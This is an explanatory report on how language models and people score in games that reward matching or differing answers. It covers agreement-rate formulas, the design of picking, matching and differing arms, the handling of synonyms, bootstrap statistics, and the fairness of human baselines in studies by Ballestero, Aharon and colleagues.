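# Measuring whether language models coordinate or diverge when the payoff rewards matching or differing

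## What are matching games and differing games, and how is agreement scored?

A researcher can study how two players coordinate by asking them the same question, such as "name any city in the world", and rewarding them based on both answers. The players cannot communicate or see each other's answers before giving their own. In a matching game, both players earn the reward only if they name the same city, while in a differing game, both earn it only if they name different cities. Economists call a matching game a pure coordination game and a differing game anti-coordination or coordinated divergence.

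Whether a city is the right answer depends on what the other player wrote. If both players write Paris, they win a matching game and lose a differing game.

Economists have played matching games with human subjects for more than sixty years, and researchers now play them with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models and about three hundred people on games that reward matching and games that reward differing. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) focused on matching and tested more than twenty models. Interest has grown because firms and individuals now let these models make decisions for them, and many rely on the same few models. It therefore matters in practice whether the models make the same choice,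 and whether they can avoid doing so when it would hurt them.

### Payoffs and equilibria

The tables below show both games with the list cut down to three cities. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the number in the cell is the reward each player receives.

Matching game:

| | Paris | Tokyo | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| London | 0 | 0 | 1 |

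Differing game:

| | Paris | Tokyo | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| London | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Game theorists usually start by looking for Nash equilibria, pairs of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Here the equilibria in which each player settles on a single city, called "pure" equilibria, are exactly the cells with a 1. The matching game therefore has three pure equilibria and the differing game has six. With n possible answers, the matching game has n and the differing game has n(n−1).

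This does not help the players much, because all the equilibria are equally good, so a theorist cannot discard some for having lower payoffs, as in many other games. Standard theory also treats the names of the options as irrelevant, so swapping "Paris" and "Tokyo" throughout the table would leave the game unchanged. A player who reasons this way cannot favor any city over another. Ballestero and colleagues call a strategy neutral if relabeling the answers leaves it unchanged, and they show that the only neutral strategy is to choose uniformly at random. If a player named Paris more often than Tokyo, swapping the two labels would change the player's behavior, so the probabilities must all be equal.

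A player who picks each of n answers with probability 1/n will match the other player with probability 1/n, whatever the other player does. This guarantees an expected reward of 1/n in the matching game and (n−1)/n in the differing game, and no strategy guarantees more. If the other player randomizes uniformly, every answer matches with probability 1/n, so the player's choice of strategy doesn't affect the expected reward.

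| Answers available | Matching equilibria | Differing equilibria | Guarantee when matching | Guarantee when differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (sides of a coin) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 (months) | 12 | 132 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 26 (letters) | 26 | 650 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 100 (numbers from 1 to 100) | 100 | 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last row is an example that Aharon and colleagues use for matching. Two players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win. Under the differing rule, the other 9,900 pairs would win. Differing is therefore much easier in theory, and the gap widens as the number of possible answers grows. With only two answers, such as heads and tails, the games are equivalent, because swapping the two labels for one player turns either game into the other.

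The equilibrium counts do not reflect one difficulty of differing games. In a matching game, both players can win by following the same instruction, such as "say Paris". In every equilibrium of a differing game, the players give different answers, such as Paris and Tokyo, but nothing in the question determines who gives which. Two players who think alike and do not randomize will therefore give the same answer and lose, however many winning pairs there are.

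### Focal points and salience

People match at rates far above 1/n because they use the labels that standard theory ignores. The classic demonstrations come from the economist Thomas Schelling. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will go, and that depends on what he predicts about her. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling called such a place a focal point. In a matching game, a focal point is an answer that stands out to players who are trying to match, even though the payoffs do not single it out.

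Schelling gave a series of small puzzles to acquaintances and others. In one, two partners win a prize if both name heads or both name tails; 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. In another, everyone wins if they all circle the same number from a list of six (7, 100, 13, 26, 99 and 555); 37 of 41 people chose one of the first three, with 7 slightly ahead of 100. When the task was to meet a stranger in New York City without arranging a place, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling described the sample as unscientific, and he suspected that Grand Central was popular partly because the respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut. These figures are not precise estimates, but a split of 36 to 6 is far from what coin-flipping would produce.

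It is harder to define what makes an answer focal. Schelling's two main factors were prominence and uniqueness, but the most prominent kind of answer may not be unique. Houses may be the most prominent features on a map, but if there are three similar houses and one crossroads, two people who each choose a house have only a one in three chance of meeting. Someone who notices this may choose the crossroads instead. In one of Schelling's trials, the map had a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

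Focal points also depend on who is playing. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to the center, but on an irregular plain, Schelling remarked, only somebody versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the center of gravity. This is a reason to be careful with language models, since a model may not pick the same focal point as a person or another model.

Economists call "standing out" salience. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three ways it can lead two people to the same answer. Asking people to name a positive number shows how the three differ.

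- Primary salience is the tendency of an answer to come to mind first when there is no reason to match or differ. A player writes 8 because 8 was the number that popped up.
- Secondary salience means choosing the answer one expects to come first to the other player's mind. The same player sets 8 aside and writes 7, on the guess that most people think of 7.
- Schelling salience means choosing an answer because it is the distinctive solution to a matching problem, whether or not it comes to mind first. The player writes 1, since 1 is the smallest positive number and anyone hunting for a shared answer can single it out.

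About two-fifths of Schelling's respondents wrote 1 when asked to match on a positive number, and Schelling attributed the choice to logic. Secondary salience involves guessing what the other player will think of, but a player can also guess what the other expects them to think of, and so on. Ballestero and colleagues cite John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which entrants pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so an entrant's own taste doesn't matter.

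A single match cannot show which kind of salience produced it. Two players who both write Paris may have reasoned about each other, or each may always write Paris. Experimenters therefore also run a control condition, called a picking arm, in which subjects name a valid answer and nothing depends on anyone else's choice.

### Language models as players

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A run is a single fresh query that carries over nothing from any other. When researchers say a model plays against a copy of itself, they mean that they compare two independent runs of the same model, usually on the same prompt, so that the runs differ only in their random draws.

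The temperature setting controls how random the model's word choices are, and lowering it shifts probability toward the most likely words. If one word is three times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is nine times as likely at temperature 0.5, and as the setting approaches zero the model almost always picks the top word. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a passage that researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers can read this passage, or sometimes only a summary of it, and look for any mention of what the other player might say. The model draws the words in this passage at random too, so two copies can reason differently and name different cities.

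For scoring, Ballestero and colleagues treat a model together with a prompt as a probability distribution over answers, for example a certain chance of Paris and a certain chance of Tokyo. They include the prompt because a change of wording can change the distribution. How often a model agrees with itself is therefore specific to the prompt and temperature used.

### The agreement rate

The agreement rate is the probability that two players, each chosen independently at random, give the same answer. If one model names answer r with probability p_r and another names it with probability q_r, both name r with probability p_r × q_r. The agreement rate is the sum of these products over all answers.

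Nobody observes the probabilities directly, so researchers run each model many times and count. Let N_i be the number of valid answers from group i, and let m_r^i be the number of times that answer r occurs among them. For two different groups, i and j, the estimate is

$$A_{ij} = \sum_{r} \frac{m_r^i}{N_i} \times \frac{m_r^j}{N_j}$$

For a single group, the pair must consist of two different members, as when one draws two cards from a deck without putting the first one back:

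$$A_{ii} = \sum_{r} \frac{m_r^i}{N_i} \times \frac{m_r^i - 1}{N_i - 1}$$

The "group" may be a sample of people or a set of runs of one model. When the runs all use the same prompt, A_ii is the model's self-agreement. When i and j are different models, A_ij is their cross-model agreement.

Suppose ten runs of model 1 give Paris six times, Tokyo three times and London once. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first run and then a second. Of these, 6 × 5 = 30 give Paris twice and 3 × 2 = 6 give Tokyo twice. None give London twice, because only one run gave it. Self-agreement is therefore (30 + 6)/90 = 0.40.

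In ten runs, model 2 answers Paris twice, Tokyo seven times and Rome once. The chance that a run of model 1 and a run of model 2 both answer Paris is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the chance that both answer Tokyo is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. London and Rome add nothing because only one model gives each answer, so cross-model agreement is 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.33.

With a reward of 1, a player's expected reward is the agreement rate (the probability that the answers match) in a matching game and one minus that rate in a differing game. If the two models gave these same answers under both rules, they would score as follows.

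| Pair | Agreement rate | Expected reward, matching | Expected reward, differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 and its copy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Model 2 and its copy | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Model 1 and model 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The differing scores are less impressive when compared with chance. A player who picked uniformly at random from just ten cities would score 0.90 on average if the other player chose from the same ten, and at least that if the other player sometimes chose a city outside them.

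The agreement rate is lower than the share of the most popular answer unless everyone gives that answer. Model 1 answers Paris 60% of the time, but two of its answers match only 40% of the time. In Schelling's coin puzzle, 36 respondents chose heads and 6 chose tails. The agreement rate is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or 0.75, although 86% of the respondents chose heads.

Drawing without replacement also matters, because if a run could be paired with itself, model 1's self-agreement would be 0.46 instead of 0.40. The error is most misleading when agreement is rare, as it should be in a differing game. Fifty runs that named fifty different cities would score 0.02, even though no two of them match.

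For any two probability distributions, the cross-model agreement rate cannot exceed the average of the two self-agreement rates. (The sum of (p_r − q_r)² over all answers is never negative, and multiplying it out gives the result.) In the example, the average is about 0.44 and the cross-model rate is 0.33. So if an experimenter replaces copies of a model with different models and agreement falls on average, the inequality already implies the direction of the change. The size of the fall measures how far apart the models' answer distributions are. An individual model can still agree with another model more than with itself. For example, a model that always answered Paris would match model 1 on 60% of draws, more often than model 1 matches itself.

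These scores depend on which answers the researcher counts as the same. If one of model 1's three Tokyo runs had been "Tokyo, Japan" and the researcher had counted it as a separate city, self-agreement would drop from 0.40 to 0.36. Before counting, Ballestero and colleagues strip accents and capital letters, correct spelling, and use another language model to merge alternative names for the same thing. A missed match lowers the score in the matching game and raises it in the differing game.

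Mehta and colleagues called this measure the coordination index, and Aharon and colleagues keep the name. Ballestero and colleagues dropped it because a high "coordination" score is a failure when the players are trying to differ. For questions with a fixed list of n options, Aharon and colleagues also report a normalized version, which multiplies the index by n. Uniform random choice then scores about 1 whatever the length of the list, and perfect agreement scores n. The coin puzzle's normalized score is 1.5. Normalizing makes it easier to see how far a group's agreement exceeds chance, but the maximum score depends on the number of options, so a 3 is perfect on a three-option question but middling on a ten-option one. Open questions such as "name any city" have no agreed number of options, so only the plain agreement rate is available.

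### Where matching and differing matter

Some tasks go well only if separate agents make the same choice. Aharon and colleagues give the example of search and rescue, where a human commander, several drones and a planning program may lose contact and still need to pick the same destination, perhaps the missing person's last known location. If the obvious choice differs from one member to another, the team will scatter, even if each choice is sensible.

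Convergence can also help the players while harming others. For example, sellers who settle on the same high price without communicating solve a matching problem at their customers' expense. In financial markets, the worry is herding. Ballestero and colleagues quote a 2023 warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that traders who rely on the same underlying model may all make similar decisions and leave the system more fragile.

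Ballestero and colleagues illustrate a differing game with an example about hiring. Half of the job seekers are highly productive and half are not. Two firms each have places for a quarter of the job seekers. Everybody applies to both firms and is equally likely to prefer either one. Each firm uses an AI agent to screen applications, and the agent has time to read either the CVs or the letters. It gives each applicant a score of 1 if they are highly productive and 0 if they are not, plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. CVs and letters are equally informative, but if both agents read the same documents, the noise is also the same, so their scores for each applicant are identical.

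When the agents read different documents, 73% of each firm's hires are highly productive. When they read the same ones, the figure is 69%.

The loss comes from both firms competing for the same applicants. With identical scores, both make offers to the half of applicants who score above 0.5, and each firm hires half of that group. A highly productive applicant has a 69% chance of scoring above this cutoff. With separate documents, the two lists of offers only partly overlap, so each firm loses fewer candidates to its rival. Each can then fill its places with offers to about 31% of applicants, which raises the cutoff to about 1.05. A highly productive applicant whose CV happens to undersell them to one firm may still impress the other with a letter, and the chance of scoring above the higher cutoff at one or both firms is 73%.

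The agents' choice of what to read is therefore a differing game with two answers. If A is the probability that both agents read the same documents, the expected share of highly productive hires is 73 − 4A percent. That share is 69% at both firms if the agents are copies that always read the CVs, and it averages 71% if each agent flips a fair coin. It reaches 73% only if something assigns the CVs to one agent and the letters to the other. The four-point difference depends on the amount of noise and the number of places that Ballestero and colleagues chose for the example, which they present as an illustration of more general results proved by other economists.

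## How is an experiment built that separates incentives from habit?

Ballestero and colleagues borrowed their basic design from Mehta and colleagues, who had compared picking with matching in people. They wrote new questions and instructions, added a differing arm, and ran all three arms on both people and language models. Each subject, whether a person or a single run of a model, took part in only one arm. If agreement is higher in one arm than in another, the likely cause is the difference in instructions.

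### The three arms

All three arms cover the same twelve topics: professional athletes, car manufacturers, cities, colors, diseases, flowers, foods, geometric shapes, letters of the alphabet, months, positive numbers and character traits. The questions are open-ended, so subjects can give any valid answer. For cities, the models received prompts with these parts:

| Part of the prompt | Picking | Matching | Differing |
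|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Please name any city in the world" | "Your task is to choose the name of any city in the world" | As in matching |
| Other player | None | Another language model names a city at the same time | As in matching |
| Condition for a reward | None | "only if both of you select the same name" | "only if both of you select different names" |
| Otherwise | None | "If your choices differ, you receive nothing" | "If your choices match, you receive nothing" |
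| Request to think | None | "Think thoroughly before you answer" | As in matching |
| Format | City between a pair of answer tags | As in picking | As in picking |

The matching and differing prompts are identical except for the payoff rule, so a systematic difference between those two arms must come from that rule. The picking prompt rightly leaves out the second player and the reward, but it also leaves out the request to think, which makes it a looser control. Ballestero and colleagues later reran the picking arm with that request to check that their conclusions held. The models' reward exists only in the prompt, whereas people could earn real money.

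Agreement in the picking arm measures habit, or primary salience. Ballestero and colleagues call it "primary monoculture" when the subjects are models, and they use "strategic monoculture" for how models adjust their agreement when they have a reason to match or differ. The agreement rate in the matching arm minus the rate in the picking arm gives the effect of rewarding matches. The rate in the picking arm minus the rate in the differing arm gives the effect of rewarding differences.

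Google's Gemma 3 27B had a self-agreement of 0.92 in the matching arm and the same score in the picking arm, where it had no reason to coordinate. Without the picking arm, its matching score, the highest of all the models, would have looked like excellent coordination.

A study that includes both games still needs the picking arm, because the games alone can't show which reward changed the model's behavior. Suppose a model agrees with itself 70% of the time when matching is rewarded and 30% of the time when differing is rewarded. If it agrees with itself 70% of the time in the picking arm, only the reward for differing had an effect, whereas a rate of 30% would mean that only the reward for matching did.

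Subtracting the picking rate can also hide a response to the reward. A model that already agrees with itself 92% of the time when picking can gain at most 8 points in the matching arm. A model that named Tokyo in every picking run and Paris in every matching run would have an agreement rate of 100% in both arms, even though the reward had changed every answer. Comparing the answers as well as the rates helps detect such changes. Ballestero and colleagues also report how often a subject's most common answer in a game differs from its most common answer when picking.

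### Models, runs and settings

Six of the sixteen models are closed, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ten are available for anyone to download, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. Ten of the sixteen are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues sent each model every prompt 50 times, which produced 28,800 responses across 16 models, 12 topics and 3 arms.

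Each model ran at its default or recommended temperature, which was 1 for eight models and 0.5 for the other eight. This mimics ordinary use but complicates comparisons between models. A model that ran at 0.5 may give the same answer more often than one that ran at 1 just because its temperature was lower.

The experiment had 301 human participants. Each answered all twelve questions for one arm in a single session, in random order, whereas each model run answered only one question. This difference matters for the statistics.

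### Turning text into answers

The agreement rate depends on how the researcher extracts answers from the models' text. A program can find answers by their tags, but about 4% of responses did not follow the format. For each of these, Ballestero and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the original question and the last 500 characters of the response. They told it to extract the answer, or to return "invalid" if the response contained no clear and valid choice. In the example they print, the response goes back and forth between bravery and kindness before settling on bravery, so extracting "kindness" would have changed the score.

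Ballestero and colleagues excluded the roughly 2% of responses that remained unusable. Five models had no responses excluded, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had 9% excluded across the three arms and two extra conditions.

Excluding a share e of the runs can move the agreement rate by at most 2e − e², which is the share of pairs that include at least one excluded run. This limit is about 4 percentage points when e is 2% and 17 when e is 9%. The real shift is probably much smaller, because it approaches the limit only if the excluded runs would have produced very different agreement from the others. That could happen if, for example, a model tends to break the format after long deliberation and also gives more unusual answers then.

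The experiment also needs a rule for excluding invalid answers, such as the research plan's example of "Rose" as a car manufacturer. The plan is to check each answer against a list of possible answers and with a language model, then manually check any answer on which the two disagree. Exclusion is especially important in the differing arm, because a subject who typed random characters would almost never match anyone and would appear to play very well.

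#### Deciding which answers are the same

Ballestero and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to merge different forms of the same answer. It turned adjectives into nouns, merged singulars with plurals, and combined acronyms and alternative names. Suppose ten runs on the disease topic produce "cancer" four times, "influenza" three times, "flu" twice and "malaria" once. There are 90 ways to draw one run and then another.

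| Treatment of "flu" and "influenza" | Draws that match | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 | 0.22 |
| One answer | 12 + 20 = 32 | 0.36 |

The score has risen by 13 percentage points, although the models' behavior has not changed. In general, if one answer occurs a times and another occurs b times among N valid answers, merging them adds 2ab/(N(N − 1)) to the agreement rate. Merging two common answers therefore raises the rate much more than merging two rare ones. With 50 runs, merging two answers that occurred once each adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

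Ballestero and colleagues merged the answers of people and models separately, so the merging may have been inconsistent. If GPT-5 had merged "flu" with "influenza" for models but not for people, two groups with identical answers could have appeared 13 points apart. An error of that size on one topic would move the twelve-topic average by only about one point, while the gap between models and people in the matching arm is 41 points. Inconsistent merging is a bigger worry for results on individual topics and for small differences between groups.

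Some merging decisions also require judgment. For example, Ballestero and colleagues count "sky blue" as a different color from "blue". Either choice is reasonable, but a researcher should make it before seeing how it affects the result. It is safer to put the distinct answers from all groups and arms into one list, remove any sign of their source, and merge them once.

#### Averaging over topics

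The main results are simple averages over the twelve topics, which have very different numbers of valid answers. There are only 12 months and 26 letters, but thousands of cities and infinitely many positive numbers.

This matters most in the differing arm. Even ideal randomization over n answers gives a self-agreement of 1/n, which is 0.083 on months and 0.038 on letters. The lowest possible average over all twelve topics would be 0.018 if the other ten had 100 answers each, and 0.010 if they had unlimited answers. The human average of about 0.04 in the differing arm is therefore closer to the best possible score than it looks.

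An average can also hide large differences between topics. In the human picking arm, 49% of participants named a rose when asked for a flower, but only 12% named April, the most popular month. Results for each topic are worth reporting alongside the average.

### Preregistration and the bootstrap

All these decisions let a researcher steer the result, even unintentionally. Preregistration limits this by putting the plan on record in advance. Ballestero and colleagues filed theirs on November 21, 2025, before they collected any data. Their main hypothesis was that models would do better than people at matching and worse at differing. The plan also specified the agreement rate as the main outcome, the rule for invalid answers, and sample sizes of 100 people per arm and 50 responses per question from each model. It did not include a rule for merging synonyms, although merging them can directly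 change the agreement rate.

The researchers disclosed two departures from their plan. They had planned to test fifteen models but accidentally collected data for a sixteenth, which they kept. They report that none of their findings depends on any one model. They also replaced the planned statistical test.

Ballestero and colleagues planned to use Welch's t-test, a common method for deciding whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They switched methods because the test treats observations as independent, and ignoring the correlation in their data would have exaggerated statistical significance. One source of correlation is that a person who likes obscure answers may give one on several topics. Another is that the pairs behind an agreement rate overlap. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but each person belongs to 99 of them, so a single unusual answer affects 99 comparisons.

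They used a bootstrap instead. This method draws many new samples from the original data and measures how much the result varies between them. It works as follows:

1. For people, draw participants at random from one arm, allowing the same person to come up more than once. Keep each person's twelve answers together.
2. For models, draw individual responses in the same way, separately for each model, topic and arm. There is nothing to keep together, because every response came from an independent run.
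3. Recalculate the agreement rates, leaving out any pair that consists of the same original response drawn twice.
4. Repeat the procedure 10,000 times.

Step 3 follows the rule that a response cannot be paired with itself. When a researcher draws 50 responses with replacement from a set of 50, about 2% of the pairs in the new sample are two copies of the same response, which always match.

The procedure resamples people and runs but not topics or models, so it indicates how much the results might change with new participants and new runs on the same twelve topics. It does not indicate how much they might change with twelve different topics or with models outside the original sixteen. Adding more topics, rather than more runs, would help with this.

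### Closed lists of options

The main alternative to an open-ended question is a short list of options. Aharon and colleagues used 28 such questions, half from an experiment in Amsterdam and half from one in Nottingham. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) describes both experiments. One question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Another offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Reusing the questions gave Aharon and colleagues human results to compare against, from around 50 participants in each city.

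They also kept the three tasks of the original experiments. In "pick", the player chooses an option and earns the points shown beside it. In "guess", the player earns the points only by correctly guessing another player's choice. In "coordinate", both players earn the points if they choose the same option. "Pick" and "coordinate" correspond to the picking and matching arms, but there is no differing arm.

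The guess task helps distinguish secondary salience (what subjects expect to come to the other player's mind) from Schelling salience (which answer best solves a matching problem). The design of Ballestero and colleagues compares picking with matching, which can reveal a response to the reward but not which kind of salience subjects rely on. If subjects guess one option but choose another when they need to match, secondary salience alone is a poor explanation.

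The guesser has to know that the other player is simply picking. Aharon and colleagues asked models to guess what another model chooses without specifying the other model's task, so a model could reasonably treat that as a matching problem. Agreement within the guess arm shows only that guessers make the same guess. To find out whether the guesses are right, a researcher would have to calculate agreement between the guess arm and the pick arm.

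Closed lists largely eliminate the problem of synonyms and let the researcher include a potential focal point. For instance, if Ontario is added to a list of US states, it stands out as the only Canadian province, even to someone who would rather visit Florida. With an open-ended question, the researcher has to work with whatever answers the subjects think of.

#### The normalized index

A closed list also has a known number of options, n, so a researcher can use the normalized index, which is n times the agreement rate. Uniform choice averages 1 on this index, but individual samples vary. For example, 90 runs split exactly evenly over five options score 0.96.

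Suppose a model divides its answers equally between two of five options. It agrees with itself about half the time, so its index is about 5/2, or 2.5. More generally, an agreement rate of A is what a player would get by choosing uniformly from 1/A options. The index is the actual number of options divided by this effective number, 1/A.

The maximum score is n, so questions with longer lists can count for more in an average. A study with lists of different lengths could instead use (nA − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement regardless of list length.

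Aharon and colleagues sometimes combine the answers of related models, such as three versions of Meta's Llama, before they calculate the index. With 90 runs of each version on a question, about two-thirds of the pairs come from different versions, so the score mixes self-agreement with cross-model agreement. If one model always chose the first of five options and another always chose the second, each would score 5 separately, but their pooled score would be about 2.5. The pooled scores are not directly comparable with the self-agreement rates of Ballestero and colleagues, even after dividing them by n.

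#### What a list costs

Models often favor options near the top of a list. Aharon and colleagues used three random orders for each question and ran each order 30 times. Ballestero and colleagues instead asked open-ended questions, so that the prompt would not make one valid answer more salient than another.

Short lists are also a poor test of differing. With five options, two independent runs of one model on the same prompt must match at least 20% of the time on average. An open-ended question about cities has a much lower minimum, which makes it easier to distinguish good performance from mediocre. A researcher interested mainly in matching, or in a particular type of focal point, may still prefer a closed list.

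### A checklist for a new study

- Include picking, matching and differing arms. Use the same wording wherever possible, and request careful thought in all three or in none.
- Record the exact model versions, temperatures, prompts and dates, and start every run afresh.
- Before collecting data, fix the topics, the number of runs, the rules for excluding and merging answers, and the statistical test.
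- Report how many responses were unusable for each model, topic and arm.
- Merge synonyms in a single list for all groups, without labels, and publish the list.
- Report each topic separately as well as the average, and give the chance rate where the number of valid answers is known.
- Keep self-agreement and cross-model agreement apart.
- When estimating uncertainty, resample whole participants for people and individual runs for models. Resample topics too if the conclusion is meant to extend beyond them.
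- If the question has a closed list, vary the order of the options and state how many there are.

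## What counts as a fair human baseline?

Researchers usually judge a model's agreement rate against a rate measured in people. Those people range from Schelling's acquaintances in the 1950s to paid online participants in 2025, and they did not all play the same game.

### Matching experiments before language models

Many of the people who answered Schelling's informal questions had a lot in common. In an interview with Region Focus (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he recalled that he was then teaching at Yale and that many respondents were students, a large share of whom chose Grand Central. He also recalled that on a cross-country trip, he and two companions all thought of a city's main post office as the obvious meeting place, because they had arranged to collect their mail at post offices along the way. Both answers depended on experiences the players shared.

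Heath, Ho and Berger (2006), in *Focal points in coordinated divergence*, put eight of Schelling's questions to a more varied group. Their participants were aged 19 to 69 and came from a national database of people who had agreed to take part in internet studies. Of the 29 people whose only aim was to match, 86% chose heads, giving an agreement rate of 0.75, the same as in Schelling's data. But none of them chose Grand Central, and 48% chose Times Square. Also, 48% chose noon, which nearly all of Schelling's respondents had chosen.

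The two surveys were about fifty years apart, so New York's focal points may have changed. The difference in participants may also matter, since the earlier ones came mostly from one university town and the later ones from a national pool. Heads has remained a focal point but Grand Central has not, which suggests that human results on places, brands or celebrities are harder to reuse than results on coins.

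Mehta and colleagues added a comparison that Schelling's questions lacked, with people who pick an answer without trying to match anyone. Heath and colleagues use dates to show why it is needed. Someone asked to name a day of the year may think first of their own birthday, but two people who want to match would do better with New Year's Day or today's date. On such a question, people could agree very rarely when picking and quite often when matching.

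Aharon and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to sort people's choices in Bardsley and colleagues' Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments by what made each option stand out. In Amsterdam, people leaned toward options at an extreme when they picked or guessed, but they relied on other features and agreed more when they had to coordinate. People in Nottingham used a wider range of features. Each city had its own fourteen questions, so this contrast may come from the questions rather than a difference between Dutch and British participants.

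### Human evidence on differing

There is less human evidence on differing, and some of it comes from games with different rules. Heath and colleagues told their participants that 80% of people belonged to Group A and 20% to Group B. They gave each participant one of four goals and promised some participants $1 for every question on which they met their goal. The thirteen questions included five new ones about cultural choices such as sports and music.

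| Condition | Goal | People | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling | Match a person in Group A | 29 | 26% |
| Coordinate | Match a person in Group A and differ from one in Group B | 32 | 26% |
| Diverge | Match a person in Group B and differ from one in Group A | 35 | 16% |
| Idiosyncratic | Differ from a person in Group A | 40 | 82% |

Heath and colleagues scored every participant against two others at once, so these success rates are not pairwise agreement rates. In the Schelling condition, success means that all three people gave the same answer. On the coin question, three people match 64% of the time, while two people match 75% of the time.

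Members of the Diverge group try to agree with one another on something the majority does not choose, which Heath and colleagues call "coordinated divergence." Their example is the young people of the 1960s who grew their hair long when their parents wore it short. Diverge participants often chose either the second most obvious answer or the opposite of the obvious one. In a question about a runoff election, 59% of the Schelling group voted for the candidate who had led the first round, while 40% of the Diverge group voted for the one who had come last. The Diverge group did not always avoid the majority's choice. When asked for a meeting place in New York, both groups chose Times Square most often.

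The Idiosyncratic condition is closer to a differing game, but its 82% makes differing look easier than it is. These participants were trying to avoid people who were trying to match, so they only had to stay away from obvious answers. In a true differing game, the other player avoids the obvious answers too. Asked to choose one of five US presidents, 63% of the Idiosyncratic group chose the obscure James Buchanan, which worked very well against people choosing Washington or Lincoln. If they had given the same answers when playing one another, they would have matched about 40% of the time, twice as often as if they had chosen at random.

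Ballestero and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments in which people played a plain differing game, without separate groups. The 97 participants in that arm are therefore the human baseline for almost all of this report's claims about differing.

### The 2025 participants

Ballestero and colleagues recruited 301 people on November 24, 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to live in the United States, speak fluent English and have an approval rate of at least 98%. The researchers randomly assigned 105 people to picking, 99 to matching and 97 to differing. The average age was about 47, slightly more than half were women, and most had attended college.

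Participants read detailed instructions and had to answer every question on a quiz about them correctly before starting. Anyone who made a mistake had to reread the instructions and try again. The models took no quiz, so a model that misunderstood the rule stayed in the data. This difference favors people in both games. A researcher could remove it by asking each model to state the payoff rule in its own words and reporting the results with and without the models that get it wrong.

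Everyone received $1 for taking part and could earn a $1 bonus. One question was drawn at random, and participants in the matching arm earned the bonus if their answer matched that of a randomly chosen partner, while those in the differing arm earned it if the two answers differed. In the picking arm, participants who gave twelve valid answers had a 50% chance of the bonus.

Participants who asked a chatbot for answers would have made the human sample look more like the models. To prevent this, Ballestero and colleagues used a CAPTCHA, disabled right-clicking and copy-paste, and hid instructions in the page that a person would not see but an AI tool might follow. A warning appeared whenever a participant switched browser tabs. Most people never switched, and many of the others switched once, perhaps to copy their Prolific ID. The median session lasted about four minutes, which left little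 time to consult a chatbot on twelve questions.

None of this would stop participants from using a chatbot on their phones, but a few people doing so would have only a small effect. If 10% of participants copied their answers from a chatbot, only 1% of pairs would consist of two copiers. Even if those pairs always matched, they would add at most one percentage point to the human agreement rate. The 18% of pairs with one copier would matter only if people matched the chatbot's answers much more or less often than they match each other's. A one-point error is trivial in the matching game but matters more in the differing game, where the human agreement rate is only about 4%.

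### Repeated runs and different people

The biggest difficulty is that the human rate comes from comparing different people who each answered once, while a model's self-agreement comes from comparing repeated runs of one model.

Suppose 100 people each have a favorite city and name it every time they are asked. Ten favor Paris, ten favor Tokyo, and so on for ten cities. One person asked twice would always give the same answer, but two different people would match only about 9% of the time, because 9 of the other 99 share any given person's favorite. Now suppose a model answers Paris in half of its runs and Tokyo in the other half. Two of its runs would match about 50% of the time, which is more often than two different people would but less often than one person asked twice.

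None of the human experiments measured how often people agree with themselves. This would be difficult to measure because people, unlike separate runs of a model, remember what they said. A researcher could repeat the question after a few weeks, but some participants would stick to their earlier answer to be consistent, and others would avoid it for variety.

This matters most when the payoff rewards differing. Two people can differ because each chooses at random or because they have different fixed ideas about what makes a good unusual answer, whereas copies of a model with the same prompt can differ only through randomness. If the 100 people in the example each named a different favorite city, no two would match, even though none of them chose at random. A low human agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that individuals are good at choosing at random.

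None of this makes self-agreement the wrong figure. The right one depends on the question.

| Question | Model figure | Human figure |
|---|---|---|
| What changes if two firms replace two employees with copies of one model? | Self-agreement | Agreement between two people |
| What changes if many people each hand a decision to a model of their choice? | Agreement across the mix of models in use | Agreement between two people |
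| Can a model stand in for a sample of people? | Agreement between runs that imitate different people | Agreement between two people from the group it imitates |
| Will a person and a model make the same choice? | Agreement between the model's answers and people's | Agreement between two people |
| Is a model more repetitive than a person? | Self-agreement | One person's agreement with themselves |

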